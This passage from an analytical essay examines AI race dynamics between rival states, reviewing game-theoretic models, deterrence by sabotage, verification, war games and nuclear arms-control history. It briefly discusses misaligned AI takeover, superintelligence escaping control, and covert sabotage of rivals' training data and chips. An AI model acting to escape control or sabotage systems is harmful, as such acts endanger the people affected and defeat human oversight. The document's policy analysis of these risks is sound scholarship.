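Two models from 2026 explain more fully when restraint serves a state's own interests. In the first, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their systems safe. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, and allows the harm to be much larger.

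When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and a small lead in speed matters a great deal, the formulas give two thresholds. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. When it is more uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence, speed matters less, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

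If one state is far ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks, while the weaker state races because cutting corners is its only chance. A shared danger could therefore restrain America more than China, or the reverse, depending on which was ahead. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a state that pauses eliminates the risk. If nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, a pause would be worth less unless it lasted long enough for someone to find out.

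In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed as they develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, there is a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may settle into either racing or "pacing", in which they keep roughly level with safety research. When it is high, only pacing is stable.

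The middle range matters most for the Trap, because the danger alone does not determine what happens there. Two pairs of firms facing the same risk could behave in opposite ways, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its competitor responds. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier, though it does not rule out a race.

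Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to China and the United States, but the model makes restraint look easier than it would be for states, because a firm that falls behind earns less and never goes out of business. If losing the race meant permanent submission to a rival, the temptation to get ahead would be stronger, and pacing would probably require a greater shared danger.

### Does a threat to humanity bind every state?

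The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity's existence is "by logical extension, an existential threat to national survival", because there can be no states without people. If he was right, the shared danger should already concern realists, who hold that states put their own survival first. A government could oppose superintelligence without caring about foreigners or future generations. Sears therefore thought realism had trouble explaining why states had failed to eliminate such threats.

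Katzke and Futerman accept that a threat to humanity is a threat to every state, but they deny that a realist state must therefore give it priority. Their example of the 10% and 20% risks shows why. A patient may rationally accept an operation with a 10% chance of killing him if his disease has a 20% chance of doing so. In the same way, a state can recognise that superintelligence might destroy it and still decide that abstaining is more dangerous.

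Sears's logic does show that a realist must count the shared danger. A government that counted only the risk of a Chinese victory would build superintelligence however small that risk was. It might then accept a 10% chance of extinction to avoid a 5% chance of defeat, which would be a mistake by its own standards. By the same standards, even a realist who is willing to race should prefer a reliable agreement that neither country will build superintelligence, because then neither faces the 10% risk or the 20% one.

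The realist case for building is strongest if defeat is as bad as extinction, and people have disagreed about whether it is since the nuclear age began. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman report that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view to the slogan. When discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race.

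Compton's ranking seems more reasonable, even for someone who cares only about their own country. Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945 and later became rich and independent, which no country could do after human extinction. A rival with superintelligence might make its victory permanent, so those examples may be too encouraging, but the defeated people would still be alive. But governments make the decision, and leaders who expect to lose power or be killed if defeated may consider defeat as bad as extinction, even if most of their citizens would not.

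## Why might rivals still race towards a danger they share?

Two governments could agree that superintelligence might kill everyone and still race to build it. Each gains an advantage by moving faster, and neither may be able to check what the other is doing. The danger could also make war more likely, since a government that fears its rival's project has a reason to attack.

### Cutting corners to finish first

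Safety work takes time and people away from making an AI more capable, so the most careful developer may finish last. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

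Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.3, which leaves at least a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more precautions, the weaker team could overtake it by taking fewer and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. If enmity is 0.5, losing matters less to the weaker team, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

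The paper's formulas give the overall chance of disaster. In the table below, μ is 1, so a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would from the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
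| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility makes a disaster more likely in every column, and so do more teams. The teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close has to cut its precautions. Extra teams can reduce the danger, however, if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

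The model shows how teams that would all prefer a safe outcome can still cause a disaster. But it assumes that every team must race and that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. It therefore supports the claim that a race erodes safety, but does not show that a race is inevitable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, and steering research towards methods that give teams little advantage for skimping on safety. Some safety work may also slow development less than the model assumes, since an AI system that does what its owner wants is a better product.

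### When racing is the best choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines whether a country would race in the first place. The study, for the American research institute RAND, gives two countries a choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by neglecting safety. The first to build AGI gets a reward, A, and the other gets a smaller reward, B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance, x, of coming first, but it is below one half. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal.

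A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma.

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, so that accelerating alone gains a country 24 before the shared cost is subtracted. If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each can expect 60. If the shared cost is 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 74, so it accelerates. If the shared cost is 40, it can expect only 44 and does better to keep its promise, provided its rival does the same.

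This prisoner's dilemma therefore differs from Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma in assuming that the advantage of moving first outweighs the shared danger. The paper's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but its model can produce either game. Katzke and Futerman rate the shared danger very high because they have superintelligence in mind. Someone who thinks AGI would be lucrative but fairly easy to control would rate it much lower.

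Tan's cancellation effect also appears in the RAND model. If the rival accelerates, a country should always accelerate too, because one racer is enough to impose the whole shared cost on both. But Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers may be more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more than 24 to the cost, a country in the example should hold back even when its rival races. A second racer probably adds some danger, since two hurried projects give two chances of losing control and each makes the other hurry more.

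A version of the model with many rounds suggests that cooperation is easier while AGI is still distant. In each round AGI may arrive, and if it does not, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose each country must commit to one pace and the shared cost is 10. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country will keep to the baseline pace if that earns it about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, the baseline pace has to earn it 14 more. Each country can also threaten to race for ever if the other cheats, but this threat is weaker when AGI is close, and it works only if each country notices the other's cheating.

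### "Better dead than Red"

Leaders who dread defeat enough may race even if they accept that the danger is large. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this problem to be worst when AI can do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if anyone ran such a process at full speed, but that a state might start it anyway because the winner could gain a lasting monopoly on power.

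Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the attitude behind the slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead several powers to risk catastrophe at the same time, which they call "global Russian roulette". Two countries that each ran an independent 15% risk would together have a 28% chance of causing a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues report that before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of setting fire to the atmosphere. A 15% risk is 50,000 times as high. They want governments to stay close to Compton's limit, but doubt that this will happen without coordination.

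In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, "better dead than Red" is an enmity above 1, a case they mention but don't analyse. Extending their formula for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability to an enmity of 2 gives a 75% chance of disaster, up from 50% at an enmity of 1. A Lowy Institute article draws the same lesson for deterrence, arguing that the threat of destruction will not stop governments from racing if they think losing their sovereignty is worse.

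The logic is sound, but it depends on how bad defeat would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the rest. If it could not, the losers might eventually catch up, and defeat would be far less frightening. Supporters of a race could reply that superintelligence would be much more powerful than AGI, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also be more dangerous to its owner.

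### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of misalignment is itself a reason to race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". America could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra work on alignment while AI was improving fastest. It could then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. If it had no lead, any slowdown would let China overtake it.

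Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level rises with its lead, so with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 allows twice as much safety as a lead of 0.3. But in the model a team gets its lead by luck, whereas a country that gets ahead by neglecting safety has already given up some of the safety it hopes the lead will allow.

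Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed, because a country in a race has to put speed before caution. Racing may also provoke the rival into speeding up, which would shrink the lead. And alignment would deal with only one of the five catastrophic risks they list, a takeover by misaligned AI. Extra alignment work might prevent that, but the people who controlled an obedient AI could still use it to rule the world. A frightened rival could still start a war, and a bigger lead would make the rival more frightened. Rapid change could still cause one disruption after another until society collapsed, and people could still gradually hand over so much to well-behaved AI systems that nobody was in charge any more.

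The best argument for speed that they discuss is that alignment research needs advanced AI. Results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger models could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow the work meant to make it safe. This is a good reason not to stop at today's models for ever. It is only a weak reason to race, though, because a slower developer would eventually have the same models and more time to study each one before the next arrived.

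Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on America reaching superintelligence without a Chinese attack and then using its lead for safety. The second step may be hard, because a six-month lead provides six months of safety work only if the government is willing to let its rival catch up, and a government that raced for fear of being overtaken might not be. It would also have to know how far ahead it was. Once a race is under way, a lead is probably better than a tie, so the argument is a fair reason not to give one away, but it is a much less convincing reason to start the race.

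### When rivals disagree about the danger

Even governments that want to act responsibly may disagree about what is safe. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse": when any of several parties can take a step alone, the least cautious one decides for all of them. If five developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. With two developers it is 36%, so a race between two governments would be less exposed to this problem than a race between many companies.

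Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk. If they do not, one sceptic can be enough to start a race. Using the same rewards as before, suppose America puts the shared cost at 40 and China puts it at 10. China will accelerate whatever America does. America would prefer that both show restraint, but since it expects China to accelerate, it should accelerate too. The result is the same if the roles are reversed, whichever country is right about the risk. America might even race because it wrongly believes that China is sceptical.

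Better evidence could reduce the disagreement, and a worried government has a selfish reason to share its evidence with a sceptical one. But a warning from a competitor may look like a trick, especially if the competitor is ahead and would benefit from a pause. A country would be more believable if it slowed its own work first, though it would then risk falling behind.

In the RAND model, countries could also cooperate without agreeing about the danger. If the first country to build AGI promised to share more of the benefits, the reward for coming second would rise. Raising it from 20 to 70 in the example would reduce the gain from accelerating alone from 24 to 9. That is less than the sceptic's estimate of the shared harm, so even the sceptic would prefer to hold back if its rival did. This would work only if both countries trusted the promise, but a sceptic might be easier to convince of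 the financial benefits than of the risk of extinction.

### Can rivals check each other?

Most of these replies depend on each country knowing what the other is doing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring that shows a state is keeping its promises can also make that state easier to attack. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the same information can reveal a state's other capabilities or give its rival a list of targets. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough for the inspecting state and tolerable for the state under inspection.

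AI seems to make this trade-off worse. To find out whether a data centre was training a superintelligence, an inspector might have to examine its code, and could learn trade secrets and military plans in the process. The inspector might also learn where the cooling system is, which could help a rival sabotage the site.

Another difficulty is that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, but military and civilian AI are closely intertwined and often do the same things. Inspectors would therefore have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

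Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and that verification has worked before under those conditions. They may be right about a government crash programme at its own site. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing projects that aim at superintelligence, and such companies also sell ordinary AI services. For now, the "dead zone" seems the better description. A treaty might change that by requiring the most dangerous work to take place in separate buildings.

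Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can readily spot undeclared data centres, and they also propose monitoring the chips. Measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places could show which country a chip was in, and the chip could shut down if somebody moved it without permission. It could also block connections to more than a certain number of other chips and prevent unauthorised training of new models. Tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, could confirm that the chips were still in the building.

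A project's purpose is much harder to determine. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules. This would address Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the rival would learn almost nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the idea is speculative, and each country would have to trust an AI system that the other might have built or tampered with.

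Vaynman and Volpe want to make military AI systems recognisable rather than try to control AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards such as watermarks or special hardware. Companies might join to keep their access to valuable markets. The plan could make military competition less dangerous, but it is poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because a superintelligence with a civilian label could escape as easily as a military one.

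Monitoring could also do harm if it revealed how capable a rival was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability often makes a disaster more likely. However, the teams in the model cannot sign agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The safest inspections would therefore reveal whether a rival was keeping its promise but not how close it was to winning.

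### Sabotage and preventive attack

A shared danger can be a reason to attack the rival that is creating it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control it. Losing control would endanger everybody, while a rival that kept control may be able to dominate everybody else. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before it is finished.

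They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. A state that expects its rivals to wreck any attempt at dominance has little reason to make one. Its rivals could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would be the last resort. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, is a precedent for the secret methods.

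Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because an AI project is easier to disrupt than to defend. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to each kind of attack and to build data centres far from cities. They also recommend enough openness to prevent anyone from bombing a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

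One great advantage of the idea over a treaty is that it does not require both sides to believe they could lose control of AI. A government that thinks misalignment is nonsense still has to worry about sabotage, which partly answers the problem of the least cautious state. The fear of being overtaken, which Allison regards as a cause of war in the Thucydides Trap, would instead keep both sides from racing.

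Rendall and colleagues are not sure cyberattacks would be enough to stop an AI project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They cite several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose 2025 essay is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk war if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively. That would be a poor deterrent, since it would do little in the early stages of a race and become most dangerous at the end.

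The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows it has been attacked and retaliates afterwards. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a country has to act before its rival finishes, when it may not know how close the rival is or even what it is building. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a government might attack because it thought its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no AI could provide that power.

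Mueller adds that secret attacks are hard to trace, so the threat of punishment may not prevent them. Hendrycks and colleagues see some benefit in this. Training runs often behave unpredictably, so a saboteur's work could pass for an ordinary fault and cause little diplomatic damage. But if an American model kept failing during a crisis, officials might blame China for what was really a bug. Sabotage could also make loss of control more likely, because secretly corrupting a model's training may leave its developer with a system that behaves in ways nobody has tested.

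Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to a moratorium does not fit easily with their plan, mutual assured AI malfunction. They dismiss a treaty to stop dangerous AI development as ineffective because nobody could verify it. Yet their plan requires states to recognise a dangerous project in time to sabotage it, and a state that could do that could probably detect a breach of a treaty too. The plan mainly adds enforcement. They may be right that states will break a treaty that has no threat of force behind it, but that is an argument for combining a treaty with their plan.

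Constant sabotage would be expensive even if it never led to war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models China and the United States and finds that both choose sabotage in a single encounter, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the cost and risk of the standoff will push governments towards inspections, and they do not want it to last for decades.

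Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that America should concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, however fast it comes. America would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, but it would not try to win the race or slow it down. Coming second would then be less frightening, which should weaken the motive to race. But a more resilient AI industry would also be harder to sabotage, so the strategy would undermine the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on as a deterrent.

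### Simulation games

Nobody has seen two great powers reach the last stage of a race to superintelligence, but people have simulated it in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, which lasted almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represent the Chinese and American governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, computing power and data to develop AI that would radically transform the world. To draw lessons, an independent expert questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

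The games often ended badly. Companies usually sided with their own country, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of models and technical secrets was among the most common events. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Several teams often developed the most advanced AI at about the same time, so a race did not always produce the single winner players had feared.

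Agreements to slow down and work on safety did not reliably prevent conflict. Players found it hard to trust each other even after signing, and deception was common. A deeper reason may have been that a safety agreement addresses the fear of an AI system that nobody controls, but not the losing side's fear of one that the winner controls. Successful safety work does not relieve that second fear and could make it worse, because a reliable system is a more useful weapon.

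The moderators' own assumptions affect these results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator, not the players, decided that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, which is a reasonable judgement. The game's designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the published findings are largely the recollections of three people who ran it. The sessions can therefore show how a race could go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

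Over the four years, the facilitators became much more worried that fear of AI could cause a direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now consider such guarantees, for democracies and other governments alike, critical to a good outcome. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a guarantee would reduce enmity, because losing would no longer mean submission. But it would have to bind a winner that nobody could then force to keep its word, so the rivals would need to agree on it, and on some way of enforcing it, before either had won.

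## What did nuclear rivals do about the danger they shared?

The Soviet Union and the United States did little about the nuclear danger at first. They failed to agree on international control in 1946, built thousands of weapons, and in the 1960s and 1970s agreed only to limited measures that suited them both. If a shared danger reliably restrained rivals, it should have restrained these two. Their case is a good test because nuclear weapons fall between dreadnoughts and an AI system that nobody can control. Each side aimed them at the other, as with battleships, but once both had enough of them, a war could ruin the side that started it.

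### Proposals for international control

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start talks on controlling atomic energy, because he expected an arms race otherwise. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr thought he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but he had mainly led the president to think that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

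After Hiroshima, radical ideas became respectable. Allison recounts that even Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed sharing the nuclear monopoly with Britain and the Soviet Union. The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. The group did not think inspections would be enough, so it wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the world's uranium and other bomb material and to carry out every dangerous activity itself.

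Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could put it in a bomb. People believed at the time that this was technically possible, but it is not. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages.

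Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the experts' report and had made its terms tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe identify another that may have mattered more, which was to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have learned how much uranium the Soviet Union had before giving up anything itself, and could then have withdrawn.

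Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and measures to check compliance would come later. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy. At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with Poland and the Soviet Union abstaining. The plan still had no chance of being adopted, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

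### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Baruch handled the talks badly. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, both thought his fight over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the Security Council's rules. Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it. But a better negotiator would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

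One reason the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on atomic control was that they disagreed about the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, and both were information the Americans lacked, about its atomic progress and about its uranium. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, wanted the Soviets to disclose both while the United States went on making bombs. Andrei Gromyko, his Soviet counterpart, wanted the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Because only one side was armed, any sequence was likely to leave one of them exposed along the way.

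Inspections involved the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Giving inspectors enough access to satisfy Washington would also have revealed bombing targets to the American air force, and openness to foreigners might have weakened Stalin's control of his country.

The governments were also less afraid of the bomb than the scientists were. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them leverage over Moscow. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Stalin seems to have feared neither the weapon nor an arms race, and he ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945.

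The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers that show how carefully he managed appearances. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were attacking it for lacking inspection, and Stalin agreed. Yet only weeks earlier, according to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Americans never considered concessions on the core terms of their plan either.

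The leaders who mattered most in 1946 felt little fear of the common danger, so that year's collapse is weaker evidence than it first seems that such fear cannot restrain rivals. It better supports the conclusion that warnings from scientists, even famous ones, may not make leaders afraid.

### The build-up and the talk of preventive war

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, just under five years after Bush and Conant's warning. The United States responded by testing a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964.

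Because of the danger, some people thought America should attack while it still could. Several generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed telling the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities destroyed with atomic bombs. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known opponent of war, wanted America to threaten the Soviet Union with war. He feared the same catastrophe in 1955, when he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on all governments to abolish war.

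America held back from attacking the Soviet Union mainly because the public was tired of war, officials expected Soviet troops to overrun Europe in reply, and those officials were so sure of their lead that they saw no hurry. Concern about a danger to all humanity had little to do with it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible information about Soviet progress might have tipped the country towards war. If so, openness between rivals does not always make them safer.

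### Locks and treaties

The agreements that did work came much later, and each covered a small part of the problem.

| Measure | Date | Years after Hiroshima | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action links on American weapons in Europe | Ordered in 1962 | 17 | Worry about weapons on allied bases, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed in 1968 | 23 | The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and China's first test in 1964 |
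| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Signed in 1972 | 27 | Two decades of building missiles and defences against them |

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. In 1962 many American weapons sat on allied bases in Europe, where a thief, a rebellious officer or an ally acting alone might have used one. The locks returned the decision to use these weapons to the president. A lock on a Soviet warhead would also protect Americans, because it would prevent a launch that Moscow had not ordered without making the warhead more powerful or accurate. Washington could therefore tell Moscow about the idea for purely selfish reasons, without any trust between them.

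The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, the closest the rivals came to nuclear war. During the crisis, President John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. According to Allison, Kennedy also expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and saw that this would lead to one missile crisis after another. Only nine countries have them today, and 185 have renounced them. The treaty is probably not the only reason, since some of those countries didn't want a bomb and others relied on American protection. The superpowers gave up very little by signing it, because they kept their own weapons and asked other countries to do without.

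In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each superpower promised not to defend its whole territory against the other's missiles. A country with a good defence might have been tempted to strike first, trusting the defence to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left, and the enemy would have built more missiles to get through it. The two sides removed both incentives by leaving their cities exposed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

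This is an odd way to deal with a shared danger, because it deliberately keeps the danger in place. It relies on deterrence, which would not restrain an AI system that had escaped control.

The timing of the treaty also doesn't fit well with power-transition theory, in which the danger is greatest when the challenger catches up. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, the two sides could not find a fair bargain. By 1972 both could destroy each other, and each had something similar to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise suggest that equal military strength might have made a deal possible in the 1940s. The Soviet economy was still much smaller than America's, however, and one pair of rivals can't refute a theory. But the case does suggest that catching up in a particular weapon can make agreement easier.

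### Sears's theory of macrosecuritisation failure

Nathan Sears gave the most systematic explanation of why states so often fail to deal with threats to all of humanity. He started from securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and persuades an audience to accept extraordinary measures. Governments usually do this to protect the nation. When the aim is to protect humanity, the process is called macrosecuritisation. Sears used the term "macrosecuritisation failure" for cases in which states do not treat a threat to humanity as an emergency that calls for joint action.

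In his 2022 doctoral dissertation, Sears argued that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. No world government can declare an emergency for humanity, so they have to do it together. Their leaders hear the technology described both as a threat to everyone and as a threat in the hands of a rival. When the second description prevails, they fear the rival more than the technology, and each power builds it.

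Sears named three things that influence which description wins:

- how stable the balance of power is
- which groups at home have the most influence over the state, and what they want
- what the leaders themselves believe about the threat

All three fit the failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946. Europe was in flux, and America's nuclear monopoly was bound to end. The American armed forces wanted to keep the bomb, and the scientists spent much of that year fighting over who would control atomic energy at home. Stalin was not afraid, and Truman was only half persuaded.

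Sears also studied the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The great powers did agree on biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1972. But the Soviet Union then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it. Great-power consensus may therefore produce a treaty without removing the danger.

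The theory may be circular. If success means that the great powers agree to act together, then saying that success depends on their agreement explains little. The three conditions are more useful because, in principle, someone could check them before knowing the outcome. But three cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

Like the Thucydides Trap, Sears's theory treats fear of a rival as the most important factor. Sears added that this fear can crowd out fear of a common danger. On his account, the shared danger exists from the start, but the rivalry determines how much attention it gets.

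### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

Matthew Rendall, who also co-wrote the October 2026 paper on superintelligence, built on Sears's ideas in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He asks how people adopt a technology that could destroy them and why they then struggle to give it up. Part of his answer is the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is fairly easy to stop, but people disagree about whether it is dangerous. By the time they agree, they have built armies, industries and alliances around it, and stopping is very hard.

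In 1946 only one country had nuclear weapons, and it had only a handful, but Truman doubted that the threat was serious enough to act on and Stalin hardly considered whether it was. By the 1960s nobody in power doubted what the weapons could do, but by then the defence of Western Europe depended on them.

Nuclear weapons are also attractive in the short run because they seem to make wars between great powers rarer, but they make any such war far worse. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall 2022) calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people alive now get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the expected harm.

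Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8%, which may seem tolerable if the alternative is a large conventional war. Over a century, the risk is about 63%. Each president could make the same calculation and leave the weapons in place, until war breaks out under one of them. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war is fairly likely, but they worry more about other things because they don't seem to think it is close and they see no easy way to prevent it.

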